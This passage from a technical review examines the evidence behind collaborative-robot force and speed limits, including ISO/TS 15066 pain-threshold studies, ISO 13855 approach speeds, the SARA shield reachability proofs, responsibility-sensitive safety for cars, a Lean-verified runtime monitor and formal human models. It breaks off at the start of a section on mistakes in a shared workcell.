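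| Place on the body | ISO/TS 15066 limit | Pain onset, Behrens and colleagues | Pain onset, Han and colleagues | Most bearable, Han and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forehead | 130 | 110 | 111 | 413 |
| Chewing muscle | 65 | 40 | 36 | 110 |
| Breastbone | 140 | 80 | 50 | 246 |
| Abdomen | 110 | 60 | 37 | 149 |
| Thigh | 220 | 140 | 87 | 261 |
| Shin | 130 | 150 | 94 | 384 |

The two laboratories' results agree closely for the forehead and chewing muscle but not for the breastbone, abdomen, thigh or shin. The Korean figures are lower at those four sites, even though all the Korean laboratory's volunteers were men, and men tended to have higher thresholds than women in the German studies. The laboratories also used different probes and tested volunteers of different ages.

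"Slight pain" may also have meant different things in different laboratories. Park and colleagues told their volunteers that the threshold was 4 to 5 on a ten-point scale, about half the peak pain of shutting a toe in a door. Lucas and colleagues took it to be level 1 on a numerical scale.

The pressure limits in ISO/TS 15066 rest on the Mainz data, and some of them may be much too high. The film that recorded pressure on the face of the probe did not reach the corners, where pressure tends to be highest, so each team estimated the pressure there in its own way. When Behrens and colleagues repeated the Mainz procedure with 11 people, the 90th percentile for the abdominal muscle was 49 N/cm², compared with 335 N/cm² in the Mainz data. They argue that such a high pressure is inconsistent with the force reported from Mainz for the same muscle, which was only 36 N.

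### What 80 newtons on the breastbone means

To turn measurements into a limit, somebody has to decide whose pain counts. Behrens and colleagues fitted a log-logistic distribution, an S-shaped curve over the logarithm of the force, to the thresholds at each place. It gives the share of people whose pain begins at or below a force y:

F(y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ln y − β₀ − β₁x) / α))

Here x is 0 for women and 1 for men. The intercept β₀ sets the median pain threshold for women, the sex effect β₁ shifts the curve for men, and the shape parameter α controls how spread out the thresholds are. For blunt clamping at the breastbone, the fitted values are β₀ = 3.61, β₁ = 0.64 and α = 0.30. Half of women should therefore feel pain once the force reaches e^3.61 = 37 N, and half of men once it reaches e^4.25 = 70 N.

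To propose a limit, the researchers chose the 75th percentile and set x to 0.7, for a workforce that is 70% male. They note that the real share of women in European manufacturing is lower than 30%. Solving for the force gives

ln y = 3.61 + 0.7 × 0.64 + 0.30 × ln 3 = 4.39

and so y is about 80 N. The 95% confidence interval runs from 66 to 96 N.

Because the limit is set at the 75th percentile, three quarters of the pain thresholds lie at or below it, and it spares only about a quarter of people from pain. Putting the proposed limit of 80 N back into the formula gives 0.93 for women (x = 0) and 0.61 for men (x = 1), so about 93% of women and 61% of men would be at or past the onset of pain. ISO/TS 15066 uses the same percentile for its pressure limits, and *Occupational Safety in Collaborative Robot Applications* (Zimmermann, 2024) gives it as the basis of the load limit that Germany's accident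 insurers recommend.

Setting x to 0.7 is also a shortcut. Each volunteer was either a woman or a man, so the fitted model gives one curve for women and one for men. In a workforce that is 70% male, 70% of people follow the men's curve and 30% follow the women's. Putting 0.7 into the formula instead produces a single curve, shifted 70% of the way from the women's to the men's, which describes neither group. The next table compares the results of different choices using the same fitted values.

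| Group | Force at which 10% feel pain | Force at which 75% feel pain |
|---|---|---|
| Women only | 19 N | 51 N |
| Men only | 36 N | 97 N |
| 70% male, one shifted curve | 30 N | 80 N |
| 70% male, true mixture | 26 N | 86 N |

At the 75th percentile the shortcut happens to be cautious, because its limit is below the 86 N that the mixture would allow. If a committee decided that no more than a tenth of workers should feel pain, the shortcut would allow too much force, 30 N instead of 26 N. In both cases, using one limit for the whole workforce makes it hard to see how unequally that limit affects the two groups.

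The women's curve is uncertain because the group that took this test included only 13 women. A sex effect may also exist where Behrens and colleagues report none. They included sex in the model only if it was statistically significant in at least two of the four kinds of test. At the forehead it was significant in none, but the groups there had 20 people or fewer, and the researchers cite an estimate that an experiment needs at least 41 men and 41 women to have a 70% chance of detecting the difference.

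A more protective limit would slow the robot arm so much that many factories would have little reason to use it. The proposed limit for a blunt impact on the breastbone is 110 N, while the force that would spare 90% of women pain is about 30 N on the fitted curve. The speed cap for contact is proportional to the permitted force, so a 30 N limit would hold the arm to little more than a quarter of the speed allowed at 110 N.

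### From pain to injury

The usual defence of these limits is that contact starts to hurt at forces well below those that injure. Behrens and colleagues cite early studies in which blunt contact began to cause bruising or swelling at about three times the force at which pain began, and none of their own 112 volunteers suffered even a slight injury. They say limits based on pain onset may be too conservative, and ask researchers to discuss limits based on the onset of injury. Han and colleagues pressed each of their 40 young male volunteers until he could bear no more. Very few had even minor bruises, and a specialist judged that none needed hospital treatment. Han and colleagues think limits based on the most pain people can bear would make robots more productive at relatively little extra risk.

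These results are reassuring about slight pain in healthy adults, but they don't test the proposed limits directly. Each volunteer stopped the test at their own threshold. A woman whose pain began at 25 N was never exposed to 80 N, although a robot operating within the limit could press on her breastbone that hard.

If the thresholds for bruising or swelling followed the same curves as those for pain, but at three times the force, an 80 N clamp would injure everyone whose pain threshold is below about 27 N. By this rough calculation, that is 25% of the women and 4% of the men on the curves. The real shares could be much lower, because people who feel pain at low forces may not bruise at low forces, and nobody has shown that the factor of three holds at the breastbone. Even so, a threefold difference between the pain and injury curves does not give each person a threefold safety margin, especially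 when the force limit is near the top of the range of pain thresholds.

Some volunteers bruised at the onset of pain. Muttray and colleagues recorded 16 minor bruises on ten people in 12,047 measurements, all on the pelvis, thigh or calf and none in the first round of measurements. They withdrew one woman from the study when bruises formed on her thigh and calf. The rate was low, but the probe was rounded, clamped slowly and pulled back the moment the volunteer pressed the button. When a stopped robot has trapped a hand, the force continues until the robot backs away or someone frees the hand.

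Sharper edges also lower the pain threshold considerably. Han, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, swung a pendulum at the upper arms and thighs of 37 men. On the deltoid muscle of the upper arm, the 75th percentile of the pain threshold was 272 N with a cylinder of 40 mm radius and 168 N with a wedge whose edge had a radius of 5 mm. Behrens and colleagues had obtained 115 N with a 30 mm foam disc and the arm strapped in place. The ISO/TS 15066 limit for the same contact is 300 N. A designer who uses one of these figures is also assuming the striker shape and the way of holding the arm behind it.

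Converting force to pressure does not solve this problem. Lucas and colleagues pressed three square metal faces against the arms of 11 men. Just above the elbow, pain began on average at 20 N with a 7 mm face, 64 N with a 14 mm face and 32 N with a 24 mm face. Dividing by the area gives average pressures of about 40, 32 and 6 N/cm², so the pressure at which pain began also varied with the size of the face. The researchers had not expected the middle size to need the most force, and they left the explanation to further studies. Most earlier experiments, including those in Mainz, used the 14 mm face.

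ISO/TS 15066 addresses the worst cases by forbidding sharp shapes on a collaborative robot. That rule covers the robot's surface, but a screwdriver bit or the edge of a metal housing held in the gripper can be far sharper than anything tested in these experiments.

### Who was not tested

If nobody took part twice, these six studies had 390 volunteers, of whom 303 were men. All three Korean studies and the one by Lucas and colleagues tested only men. None of the six accepted anyone under 16. ISO's standard on the position of safeguards applies from the age of 14, so its distance rules may cover teenage trainees who are younger than anyone in the pain studies.

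The Mainz team excluded anyone who was pregnant, had osteoporosis, a clotting disorder or a painful illness, or took painkillers or blood thinners. Some of these people were excluded because the measurement itself might be dangerous for them. Muttray and colleagues warn that their results cannot readily be transferred to people who are ill. In someone with thin skin or brittle bones, injury might begin before pain does, in which case a limit based on pain would not protect them. This is one reason not to use the industrial limits for a dressing robot. Another is that ISO/TS 15066 does not apply to non-industrial robots.

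The evidence on age is mixed. Age made little difference to thresholds in the Mainz study, while Park and colleagues found thresholds up to about a third lower in men under 30 than in older men. Lucas and colleagues cite research that found lower thresholds in older people. The men in Park's study were all 50 or under, so the study provides little evidence about workers nearing retirement.

Volunteers may also differ from their colleagues in temperament. In Mainz, 77 of the 100 scored below average for neuroticism, the tendency to worry and feel distress, as might be expected of people who agreed to be hurt more than 80 times. An anxious worker might report pain sooner.

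Data are missing for some parts of the body, either for some people or for everyone. Neither German team tested women on the pectoral muscle, so its limit comes from men alone. Behrens and colleagues left out the neck muscle because their doctors feared that a blow could damage nearby nerves. They estimated its limits by multiplying those for the temple by 1.2, the ratio between the two places in the Mainz pressure data. The Mainz team pressed slowly on the neck muscle but avoided the eyes and larynx.

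### Revising the limits

DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* reports that the German results have gone to the standards committees for the next revision of ISO/TS 15066. ISO closed an earlier revision project in February 2025. Its successor, ISO 15066-1, began on 23 June 2025, according to *Collaborative Safety*, an entry in the project list of DIN, the German standards institute. The planned title refers to "biomechanical thresholds and data" and covers contact with moving machine parts as well as robots. In February 2026 ISO returned a related draft report to its committee; that report deals with mechanical limits for contact between people and machinery in general.

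If the committee adopted the proposals of Behrens and colleagues, the clamping limit at the breastbone would fall from 140 N to 80 N. According to their model, 140 N is at or past the onset of pain for 91% of men and 99% of women. If the committee based the limit on the most that people can bear, as Han and colleagues suggest, it could rise to nearly 250 N. The committee can use the measurements to estimate roughly how many people each limit would hurt, but how many it is acceptable to hurt is a moral judgement.

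The 2025 edition of ISO's robot standard created a class of small, slow robots that can exert no more than 50 N. That is below the lowest force limit in ISO/TS 15066, which is 65 N for the face, but nine out of ten Mainz volunteers felt pain in the chewing muscle by 26 N, about half the force such a robot can exert. *New standards for industrial robots* (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025) justifies the 50 N figure by the Mainz study and describes it as below the pain-onset limit for every part of the body tested. This mistakes the force limit for the threshold at which pain begins.

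### How fast people approach

Speed and separation monitoring does not need pain thresholds, but it depends on how fast the person is assumed to move. The two usual values, 2.0 m/s up to half a metre and 1.6 m/s further out, come from ISO 13855, a standard on safeguards. The higher value represents a reaching arm, which can get to the danger without the person taking a step, and the lower value represents walking.

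Engineers usually trace these constants to measurements of people walking and reaching. In the 2024 edition, ISO instead justifies them as "time tested and proven in practical experience". An informative annex explains the standard's values, but the note that makes this claim gives no sample, spread or percentile. An engineer can calculate what share of women will feel pain at 80 N on the breastbone, but can't use the note to calculate what share of workers walk faster than 1.6 m/s.

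Light curtains positioned by these rules have guarded machines for many years. That experience is evidence, but it tests the whole distance formula, including its margins, and not just the assumed speed. At the screwdriving table, the stopping distance includes 0.1 m for sensor error. If the sensor is exact, the arm can stop in time for a worker moving at 1.8 m/s. A factory could therefore have many approaches at 1.7 m/s and no accidents, and its managers might wrongly conclude that nobody moves faster than 1.6 m/s.

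Speed also differs from pain in that it depends more on the particular approach than on the person. The same worker may walk slowly to the table all morning and lunge once for a falling screw. Suppose only one approach in 200 is faster than 1.6 m/s, and a worker approaches the table 300 times in a shift. If the approaches are independent, the chance of at least one fast approach during the shift is 78%. Most fast approaches would do no harm, since the arm may be at rest or turned away, but the assumption about speed would still be false in most shifts.

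To find that share, researchers would have to record ordinary work, including by people in a hurry and people who have worked near the machine for months. The German trial with a virtual robot compared how often people entered the detection zone, but those counts would not show how often anyone exceeded 1.6 or 2.0 m/s.

The 2024 edition of ISO 13855 adds dynamic separation distances for systems that track people. These distances change as the machine moves, and the standard gives one calculation for when the person's direction of approach is known and another for when it is not. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, guidance from a manufacturer of safety equipment, describes the new calculations as more complex and some of the requirements as stricter.

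Tracking reduces the dependence on a fixed speed but doesn't remove it, because a worker standing still can lunge while the arm is stopping. The controller therefore also needs a bound on how quickly a person can speed up, which must also come from measurements of people.

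## Proofs that hold for any movement within stated bounds

If engineers assume a limit on how fast a person can move, they can prove a robot safe without predicting what the person will do. They calculate everywhere the person's body could be before the robot comes to rest, and let the robot move only if it will stay clear of all those places. The proof holds for any worker who stays within the speed limit, whatever their experience or reason for moving.

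Jakob Thumm and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich take this approach in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*. Their system, SARA shield, is a safety shield, a layer of software that checks each planned movement before the robot makes it, so the planner can be a neural network whose choices nobody can foresee.

### One control cycle

On the laboratory's robot arm, the shield ran in 6 ms cycles. In each cycle, it took the next 6 ms of the intended movement and added a braking movement that would bring the arm to a full stop along the same path. It then computed reachable sets for the whole period up to the stop.

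The shield represents every robot link and every part of the body as a capsule, a cylinder with rounded ends. The robot's capsules are tight because its path is known to within a small tracking error. The person's capsules start from the measured position, with an allowance for measurement error and delay, and grow in every direction at 1.6 m/s. The shield divides the period into short intervals, and the plan passes if, in every interval,

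Rᵢ ∩ Hⱼ = ∅ for every robot link i and body part j

where Rᵢ and Hⱼ are the spaces that the link and the body part could occupy. In other words, no robot capsule may overlap a human one. Capsules make this quick to test, because two of them overlap only if their centre lines come closer together than the sum of their radii. If the plan passes, the arm makes the intended movement for 6 ms. Otherwise it follows the braking movement from the last plan that passed.

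Suppose the arm at the screwdriving table is moving towards the worker's hand at 1 m/s and can brake evenly to a standstill in 0.4 s. It covers 0.006 m in the intended step and 0.2 m while braking, which makes 0.206 m in 0.406 s. In that time the hand could cover 1.6 × 0.406 = 0.65 m. With 0.04 m for sensor error and delay, the plan passes if the gap is larger than

0.206 + 0.65 + 0.04 = 0.896 m.

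The sensor reports a gap of 0.95 m, so the arm carries on. If the hand is approaching at the full 1.6 m/s, the gap shrinks by 0.0156 m per cycle. The next three plans pass, at gaps of 0.934, 0.919 and 0.903 m, but the fifth fails at 0.888 m. The arm then brakes, using the movement that the shield verified in the fourth cycle. The arm and hand together can cover 0.84 m while the arm brakes, so they end up 0.048 m apart, or 0.008 m if the sensor error is as large as the allowance for it.

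The fixed formula required 1.2 m at this table. Most of the reduction in distance comes from replacing the arm's reaction time of 0.1 s with a single cycle, and a slower sensor would reverse it. The shield also accounts for the arm's direction and speed. A gap of about 0.5 m is enough if the arm is moving away from the hand at 1 m/s, and 0.22 m is enough if it is approaching at only 0.25 m/s, because it can then stop in 0.1 s.

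Each check covers less than half a second of future movement, but a proof by induction extends the result to the whole shift. The claim is that at the start of every cycle, the robot has a verified way to stop. This is true at the beginning, when the arm is at rest. Suppose it is true at the start of some cycle. If the new plan passes the check, the arm carries out the plan's first step and can use its braking movement next. If the new plan fails, the arm continues with the old braking movement, which the earlier check covered all the way to the stop. Either way, the claim is true at the start of the next cycle, and therefore at the start of every later one.

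The induction relies on the assumption that a stationary robot is safe. This is reasonable beside a factory table, but a robot that helps someone dress could hurt them by stopping suddenly. A proof for a dressing robot would need a different safe state to fall back on, such as a loosened grip.

### Classifying contact and limiting its energy

A rule against all contact also prevents useful work. *Human-Robot Gym* (2023), a collection of simulated tasks for training robots by trial and error, describes the rule as too restrictive for handovers. Its version of the shield has a mode that slows the robot to 5 mm/s and then permits contact. At that speed, the last 20 cm of a handover would take 40 seconds.

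The newer SARA shield lets the robot touch people at higher speeds by first working out whether the contact could trap them. A hand in free space moves aside when an arm hits it, while a hand against a table cannot. According to experiments on skin injury that *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* cites, critical injuries from free contact began at impact speeds 5 to 20 times higher than those from clamping. For each link, body part and interval, the shield therefore requires

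no contact ∨ (free ∧ E < E_free) ∨ (clamping possible ∧ E < E_clamp)

where ∨ means "or", E is the robot's kinetic energy at the link concerned, and the other two energies are limits for the body part.

To classify a contact as free, the shield has to rule out trapping against a fixed object and trapping between two robot links. It can rule out trapping against a fixed object if the body part cannot reach the object, the gap is wider than the body part, or every point on the link is moving away from the object. Checking only the nearest point is not enough, because one end of a turning link can rise from a table while the other comes down on it. The shield rules out trapping between two links in much the same way, and it can ignore pairs that the robot's design prevents from closing on each other. If several body parts could be touching, such as two hands under the same gripper, it adds their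 thicknesses and applies the lowest of their limits.

The energy depends on the speeds of the joints and the distribution of the arm's mass:

E = ½ q̇ᵀ B q̇

Here q̇ is the list of joint speeds and B is the inertia matrix, which plays the role of mass in ½mv². The calculation leaves out joints beyond the link that touches the person, because they do not affect the motion of the point of contact. The limits in joules for two parts of the body are as follows.

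| Shape of the robot's surface | Hand, clamped | Hand, free | Chest, clamped | Chest, free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 0.49 | 0.49 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Wedge | 0.05 | 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Edge | 0.02 | 0.375 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Sheet | 0.11 | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.5 |

In one experiment the arm had an effective mass of 4.26 kg at the point of contact. If its kinetic energy is approximated as ½mv², it could touch a hand with a sharp edge at up to 0.42 m/s if the hand is free, but only 0.10 m/s if the arm might clamp it.

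The energy limit for a wedge striking a free hand is four times the limit for a blunt surface because the two limits come from different kinds of research. The blunt limits come from the ISO standard, whose contact limits are largely about pain. The limits for sharp shapes come from tests of skin damage on animal dewclaws, which the researchers assume resemble human skin. A wedge could therefore cause a good deal of pain while staying within its limit.

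### How much work the robot gets done

To compare SARA shield with other methods, the researchers recorded six people doing five three-minute tasks next to a stationary robot: stacking blocks, building a tower, solving a puzzle, driving screws and assembling robot modules. In simulation, the robot then moved back and forth between two points on the table while the 30 recordings played. The results table shows how much of its path the robot completed with a sharp gripper, compared with a robot that ignored the person. The last column shows whether the method is provably safe under the paper's assumptions.

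| Method | Path completed | Provably safe |
|---|---|---|
| Stop when anyone is within 1.17 m of the robot's base | 6.8% | Yes |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% | No |
| Stop at the last moment that avoids contact | 59.2% | Yes |
| Slow to 0.25 m/s when anyone is within 0.73 m of the base | 64.5% | No |
| Limit speed by the arm's effective mass, assuming the person is still | 80.4% | No |
| SARA shield, treating every contact as clamping | 82.3% | Yes |
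| SARA shield | 92.5% | Yes |

Classifying contacts raised the result by about ten percentage points. The improvement was just as large with a blunt gripper, which is hard to explain because the limits for blunt contact are the same for clamped and free contact. The paper does not discuss this.

People may move differently when the robot beside them is moving, so the researchers also ran the shield on a real robot arm while a user did the same tasks. The robot completed 93.7% of its path, compared with 55.9% under the no-contact rule.

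The researchers tested the contact limits on instruments instead of people. A certified device measured the clamping force five times for each combination of five body parts and four gripper shapes, and all 100 readings were within the limits. The arm also hit a pendulum 145 times without exceeding the permitted energy. In the faster collisions, the pendulum gained much less energy than the limit allowed. The researchers had assumed that collisions were perfectly elastic, but they suspect that these were not, in which case the pendulum's swing would understate the energy of the impact.

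The shield limits the force of the initial blow. If the arm then keeps pressing, a separate force sensor has to trigger a response, which took up to 100 ms in these tests. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) has since used the shield's energy limits for blunt contact to check a robot in a factory.

### Testing the assumptions against real people

*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* lists "arbitrary human motion" among the things it covers, but its assumptions narrow this considerably.

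The bound of 1.6 m/s applies to every part of the body, including the hands, so a worker who reaches at 2.0 m/s, the speed ISO anticipates, will exceed it. In *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026) raise the bound to 2.0 m/s. At the screwdriving table, this would increase the required gap from 0.90 to 1.06 m. Before testing their system, they removed all recorded movements that exceeded the bound, so their results cannot show how often people move faster than it allows.

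The shield also assumes that nobody moves into a hurtful contact. Its energy calculation includes only the robot's energy, as in most methods that permit contact. Yet the speed assumption allows a hand to approach at 1.6 m/s. The ISO standard gives a typical hand an effective mass of 0.6 kg. At 1.6 m/s it carries 0.77 J, which exceeds the 0.49 J limit for a blunt contact even if the robot arm is at rest. If the robot arm is approaching at 0.4 m/s, the closing speed is 2.0 m/s rather than the 0.4 m/s the shield assumed. Collision energy rises with the square of the closing speed, so this collision has 25 times the assumed energy.

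An attentive worker will probably pull back from the arm, but someone who has worked beside it for months may reach past it without looking, and someone with muscle spasms may be unable to avoid it. For these last two, the energy guarantee is much weaker than the guarantee that the arm will stop before contact, which already accounts for how fast they move.

The shield rules out clamping when a gap is wider than the body part, so it needs an upper bound on body size. It uses the 95th percentile from a German standard on body measurements, and someone has to tell the system when a larger person is working there. By definition, 5% of people exceed the bound for any given measurement. The shield models five parts of the body, so between 5% and 25% of people exceed at least one bound, depending on how often the same people exceed several.

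Underestimating body size can make the shield permit too much contact energy. Suppose the shield assumes that a forearm is at most 11 cm thick, but a worker's forearm in a padded sleeve is 13 cm. When the gap between a sharp edge and the table is 12 cm, the shield classifies the contact as free and permits 0.375 J instead of 0.02 J, almost 19 times as much. A worker with thick forearms exceeds the size bound all day, whereas a worker may exceed the speed bound only once in a thousand reaches. Bodies also change, for instance during pregnancy, so measurements may need updating within months.

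Finally, the sensors must measure the person's pose with a bounded error and delay. The experiments used a motion-tracking system, and the researchers say that laser scanners or depth cameras would also work. The error may depend on the person. Loose clothing can hide an elbow, and a tracker designed around standing adults may locate a wheelchair user less accurately. If the system relies on markers attached to the body, it creates no capsules for a visitor without them, and the shield will approve every plan. The shield also needs a map of everything a person could be clamped against, so a toolbox left on the table would be a hazard that the shield does not check for.

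### The price of covering more people

Wider bounds would avoid some of these failures but make the robot stop more often. Under the no-contact rule, the arm at the table would need a gap of about 1.46 m to cover a fall at 3 m/s, even with the shield.

The bounds are already wide. In the 0.4 s before the arm stops, the worker's hand could be anywhere in a ball of 0.69 m radius, a volume of about 1.4 m³. Much of that space is behind the worker or could be reached only if the hand reversed direction instantly. Thumm and colleagues call such models "highly conservative" and replace them with learned predictions, which are smaller but correct only with a certain probability.

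The loss in performance also depends on whom the robot works with and what they are doing. Under the no-contact rule, the share of the path that the robot completed had a standard deviation of almost 20 percentage points across the 30 trials, compared with about 6 for the full SARA shield. A rule that is equally safe for everyone can make the robot far less useful to some people than to others. The arm may hardly move when a worker leans over the table, which would give that worker a reason to try to bypass the shield.

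### Reasonable bounds on the road

Bounds on what people can physically do are impractical for cars. A car travelling at 50 km/h that reacts in 0.5 s and brakes at 0.7 g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, takes about 2.5 s to stop. If every pedestrian might approach it at 1.6 m/s, it would have to stay 4 m away from everyone on the pavement. Stopping isn't necessarily safe either, because another vehicle can hit a stationary car. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) gives the example of a car surrounded by others on a highway, where nothing it does can rule out a collision.

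Their alternative, responsibility-sensitive safety, was developed at the driver-assistance company Mobileye. It considers what a careful driver may reasonably assume other people will do, rather than everything they could do, following the duty of care in tort law. The goal becomes that the car never causes an accident, though others may still crash into it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prefer this to evidence from test driving, because showing that a car causes no more than one death per billion hours would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and any change to the planning software would mean starting again.

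When one car follows another, the rear car must keep a distance of at least

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)² / 2bᵣ − v_f² / 2b_f

or zero if the result is negative. Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, and a is the most it may accelerate during that time. The rear car then brakes at bᵣ or harder, and the front car is assumed to brake no harder than b_f. The first two terms give the distance that the rear car covers before braking, the third gives its braking distance, and the last subtracts the front car's braking distance.

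Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, calculate this distance for two cars at 25 m/s, or 90 km/h, with a response time of 0.5 s and an acceleration of 0.3 g. If the rear car can brake at 0.6 g and the front car at 1 g, the formula gives

12.5 + 0.4 + 59.5 − 31.9 = 40.5 m.

If the distance becomes too short, the rear car must start braking within its response time and keep braking until the distance is safe again. A rear car that follows this rule will never hit the car in front, provided the front car brakes no harder than assumed and does not reverse. The proof is by induction, much like SARA shield's.

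The front car may be physically able to brake harder than assumed. At 1.2 g it would stop in 5.3 m less, and the rear car could hit it. Leaving out the formula's last term would cover any possible braking, because the front car would be treated as if it could stop instantly, but the distance would rise to 72.4 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject this because traffic could not flow normally. They want regulators to choose reasonable values, which could differ between dry roads and ice.

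This proof holds even if a human driver in front is slow to react, since only the rear car has to respond. When two cars approach each other in the same lane, both have to brake, so the proof depends on the other driver's response time too. At 50 km/h, a driver who takes one second longer than assumed travels another 14 m before braking.

For a pedestrian standing on a residential street, the paper assumes a response time of 0.5 s and an acceleration and braking rate of 2 m/s². The pedestrian could then move 0.5 m before stopping, so a car has to be able to stay outside that radius. The paper notes that the sprinter Usain Bolt accelerates at an estimated 3.09 m/s², which would increase the distance to almost 1 m. Many pedestrians would keep moving for longer than half a second, which would also increase the distance.

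At a crossing where the pedestrian has a red light, a car may assume that the pedestrian will wait. If the pedestrian steps out when the car is too close to stop, the car is not responsible for the collision. If there is room to stop, the car must brake even though it has priority. It must also take evasive action when another road user makes a mistake, as long as doing so would not cause another accident.

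These rules suit people who behave predictably. A young child or a person with dementia may walk out against the light, and the car could hit them without invalidating the proof. SARA shield has a similar weakness, since anyone who can run can exceed its 1.6 m/s bound. The two approaches differ only in degree and in how openly their designers discuss responsibility for what happens outside the bound.

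Matthias Althoff, who later co-developed SARA shield, and his colleagues take a middle course in *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018). They compute reachable sets for other road users but leave out behaviour for which those road users alone would be to blame.

### Objections to responsibility-sensitive safety

Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, treats the rules as a form of assume-guarantee reasoning, which breaks the general goal of safety into conditions a computer can check. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies the distance rules for cars moving in the same direction and in opposite directions. Most criticism concerns the values engineers put into the formulas, but researchers have also found a gap in the mathematics.

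The original formula compares where the two cars stop. Koopman and colleagues point out that a rear car with much better brakes could hit the front car while both are still moving, even though its calculated stopping point is further back. If both cars are travelling at 25 m/s and the front car brakes at 0.3 g and the rear car at 1 g, the original formula requires no gap, while their corrected version requires 1.4 m.

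The harder problem is that nobody knows the true values. The front car's braking depends on its tyres, its brakes and the strength of the driver's leg, while the rear car's brakes may be wet or overheated. The road may also be icier under one car than under the other. In the worst conditions that Koopman and colleagues consider, with the rear car on ice and the front car on a good surface, the safe distance exceeds 700 m, which would be impractical to keep on dry roads.

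One proposal is to divide driving conditions into many small regions, such as flat dry roads or steep icy ones, each with its own bounds and proof. The car estimates which region it is in and keeps the corresponding safe distance. The approach can also account for people. A car could drive more slowly when children are nearby, and slow to a crawl when a ball rolls into the road. If it assumed instead that a child was hiding behind every parked vehicle, traffic would come to a standstill.

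Intel, which was using the rules in test cars with Mobileye, supported this work and employed one of the three researchers. Their solution makes the assumptions more realistic, but the car's choice of region is still probabilistic. If the car classifies a street as free of children and a child runs out, the proof for that region does not apply.

Blame can also be hard to assign. Under the rules, it depends on how each car behaved after the situation became dangerous. *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (2018) shows that, because of delays, two cars may place that moment at different times. The paper adds that it is not obvious such a moment always exists.

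In *Vision Zero* (2019), Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues address the worry about traffic flow and propose adding a preventive system based on their model to ordinary cars. They argue that it could greatly reduce deaths and serious injuries without slowing traffic indiscriminately. Their argument depends on regulators finding values strict enough to prevent crashes and loose enough for people to accept.

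### A monitor proved correct in Lean

Even with suitable bounds, a robot can be unsafe if the program that applies them contains a mistake. The proof for SARA shield covers mathematical formulas, which programmers still have to turn into code. *LeanSafeHRC* (Rashid, 2026) avoids this step for a simpler kind of runtime monitor. The monitor is written in Lean 4, a language for writing both programs and proofs that a computer can check, so the proofs apply to the program itself.

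An engineer sets four thresholds for the monitor: a warning distance, a stopping distance, a maximum robot speed and a maximum contact force. The monitor compares each set of readings with these thresholds and assigns one of four risk levels. It lets the robot continue at "safe", slows it at "warning", and triggers a protective stop at "danger" or an emergency stop at "emergency". Excessive speed raises the level to at least "warning", and excessive force to at least "danger", whatever the distance.

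Rashid proves that the monitor never chooses an action that its policy forbids at the current risk level, and that it lets the robot continue only when the level is "safe". A monitor that kept the robot permanently in emergency stop would meet both requirements, because the policy permits an emergency stop at every level. Another theorem rules this out by showing that the monitor always picks the least restrictive action permitted. A robot for which an emergency stop is itself dangerous would need a different policy and new proofs.

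The monitor gave the expected response in seven test scenarios, from an empty workspace to an emergency. Rashid has not yet connected it to a robot or to live sensors. The monitor evaluates each set of readings separately and does not calculate how far a person could move before the robot stops, so the engineer has to allow for that movement when choosing the stopping distance.

The theorems hold for any thresholds, and Rashid leaves it to the people building each application to show that the thresholds they choose are suitable. The screwdriving table needs a stopping distance of 1.2 m or 1.4 m, depending on the speed assumed for the worker, but the proofs would also hold for 0.1 m, which a hand moving at 2.0 m/s covers in 0.05 s.

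## Model checking with explicit models of people

SARA shield uses a limit on how fast a worker can move and no information about the worker's task. Other researchers instead write down the steps a person is supposed to carry out, add mistakes the person might make, and combine this human model with a model of the robot. A model checker then searches the combined model for violations of the specification.

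The search can reveal hazards that depend on the order of events, which a speed limit cannot represent. For example, a worker might reach back to adjust a part just after signalling the robot to start. But any guarantee holds only if people behave in ways the model allows.

### From correct steps to mistakes

Suppose the worker at the screwdriving table must put the housing in the fixture, close the clamp, withdraw both hands and then press a start button. If the worker skips the clamp, the housing can spin when the screwdriver touches it. If the worker repeats the first step by straightening the housing after pressing the button, their hand is under the moving screwdriver.

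If the worker can do each of the four steps once, skip it or do it twice, the task has 3⁴ = 81 versions, not counting differences in when the repeats happen. Only nine of these contain at most one mistake. A task with 20 steps has about 3.5 billion versions, but only 801 with at most two mistakes, so limiting the number of mistakes makes the search far easier.

*How to Formally Model Human in Collaborative Robotics* (Askarpour, 2020) surveys the main ways to model humans. Task models break a job into small actions, like the four steps above. They usually describe correct behaviour, and engineers must build a new one for each job.

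Cognitive models represent the knowledge and reasoning behind people's actions. ACT-R, for example, has separate modules for remembered facts and for procedures, and could represent a worker who makes mistakes because they trust the robot too much. But it lacks the formal definition that verification tools require, so engineers must first translate and simplify it. Another cognitive model, SOAR, allows only one operation at a time, so it cannot represent someone signalling to a robot while walking towards it. Programmable user models are easier to formalise. They separate deciding to act from acting, and researchers have made versions for naive and experienced users. But their detail can still give the model checker too many states to search.

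Probabilistic models also include how likely each action is. Askarpour suggests that engineers could save money by not installing an expensive protection against a dangerous action if that action is rare enough. Judging how rare it is requires reliable data, which are scarce. Phone and GPS records can show someone crossing a room but not handing a part to a gripper.

Researchers can add human errors to any of these models. No classification of these errors is generally accepted, but one list that Askarpour describes has eight types: a person may repeat an action, omit it, do it too early, do it too late, reverse the order of two actions, replace one action with another, insert one from elsewhere in the task, or do something unrelated. In the survey's summary table, only one approach, which Askarpour developed with colleagues, is fully formal, includes errors and suits robots that share a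 workspace with people.

### Mistakes in a shared workcell

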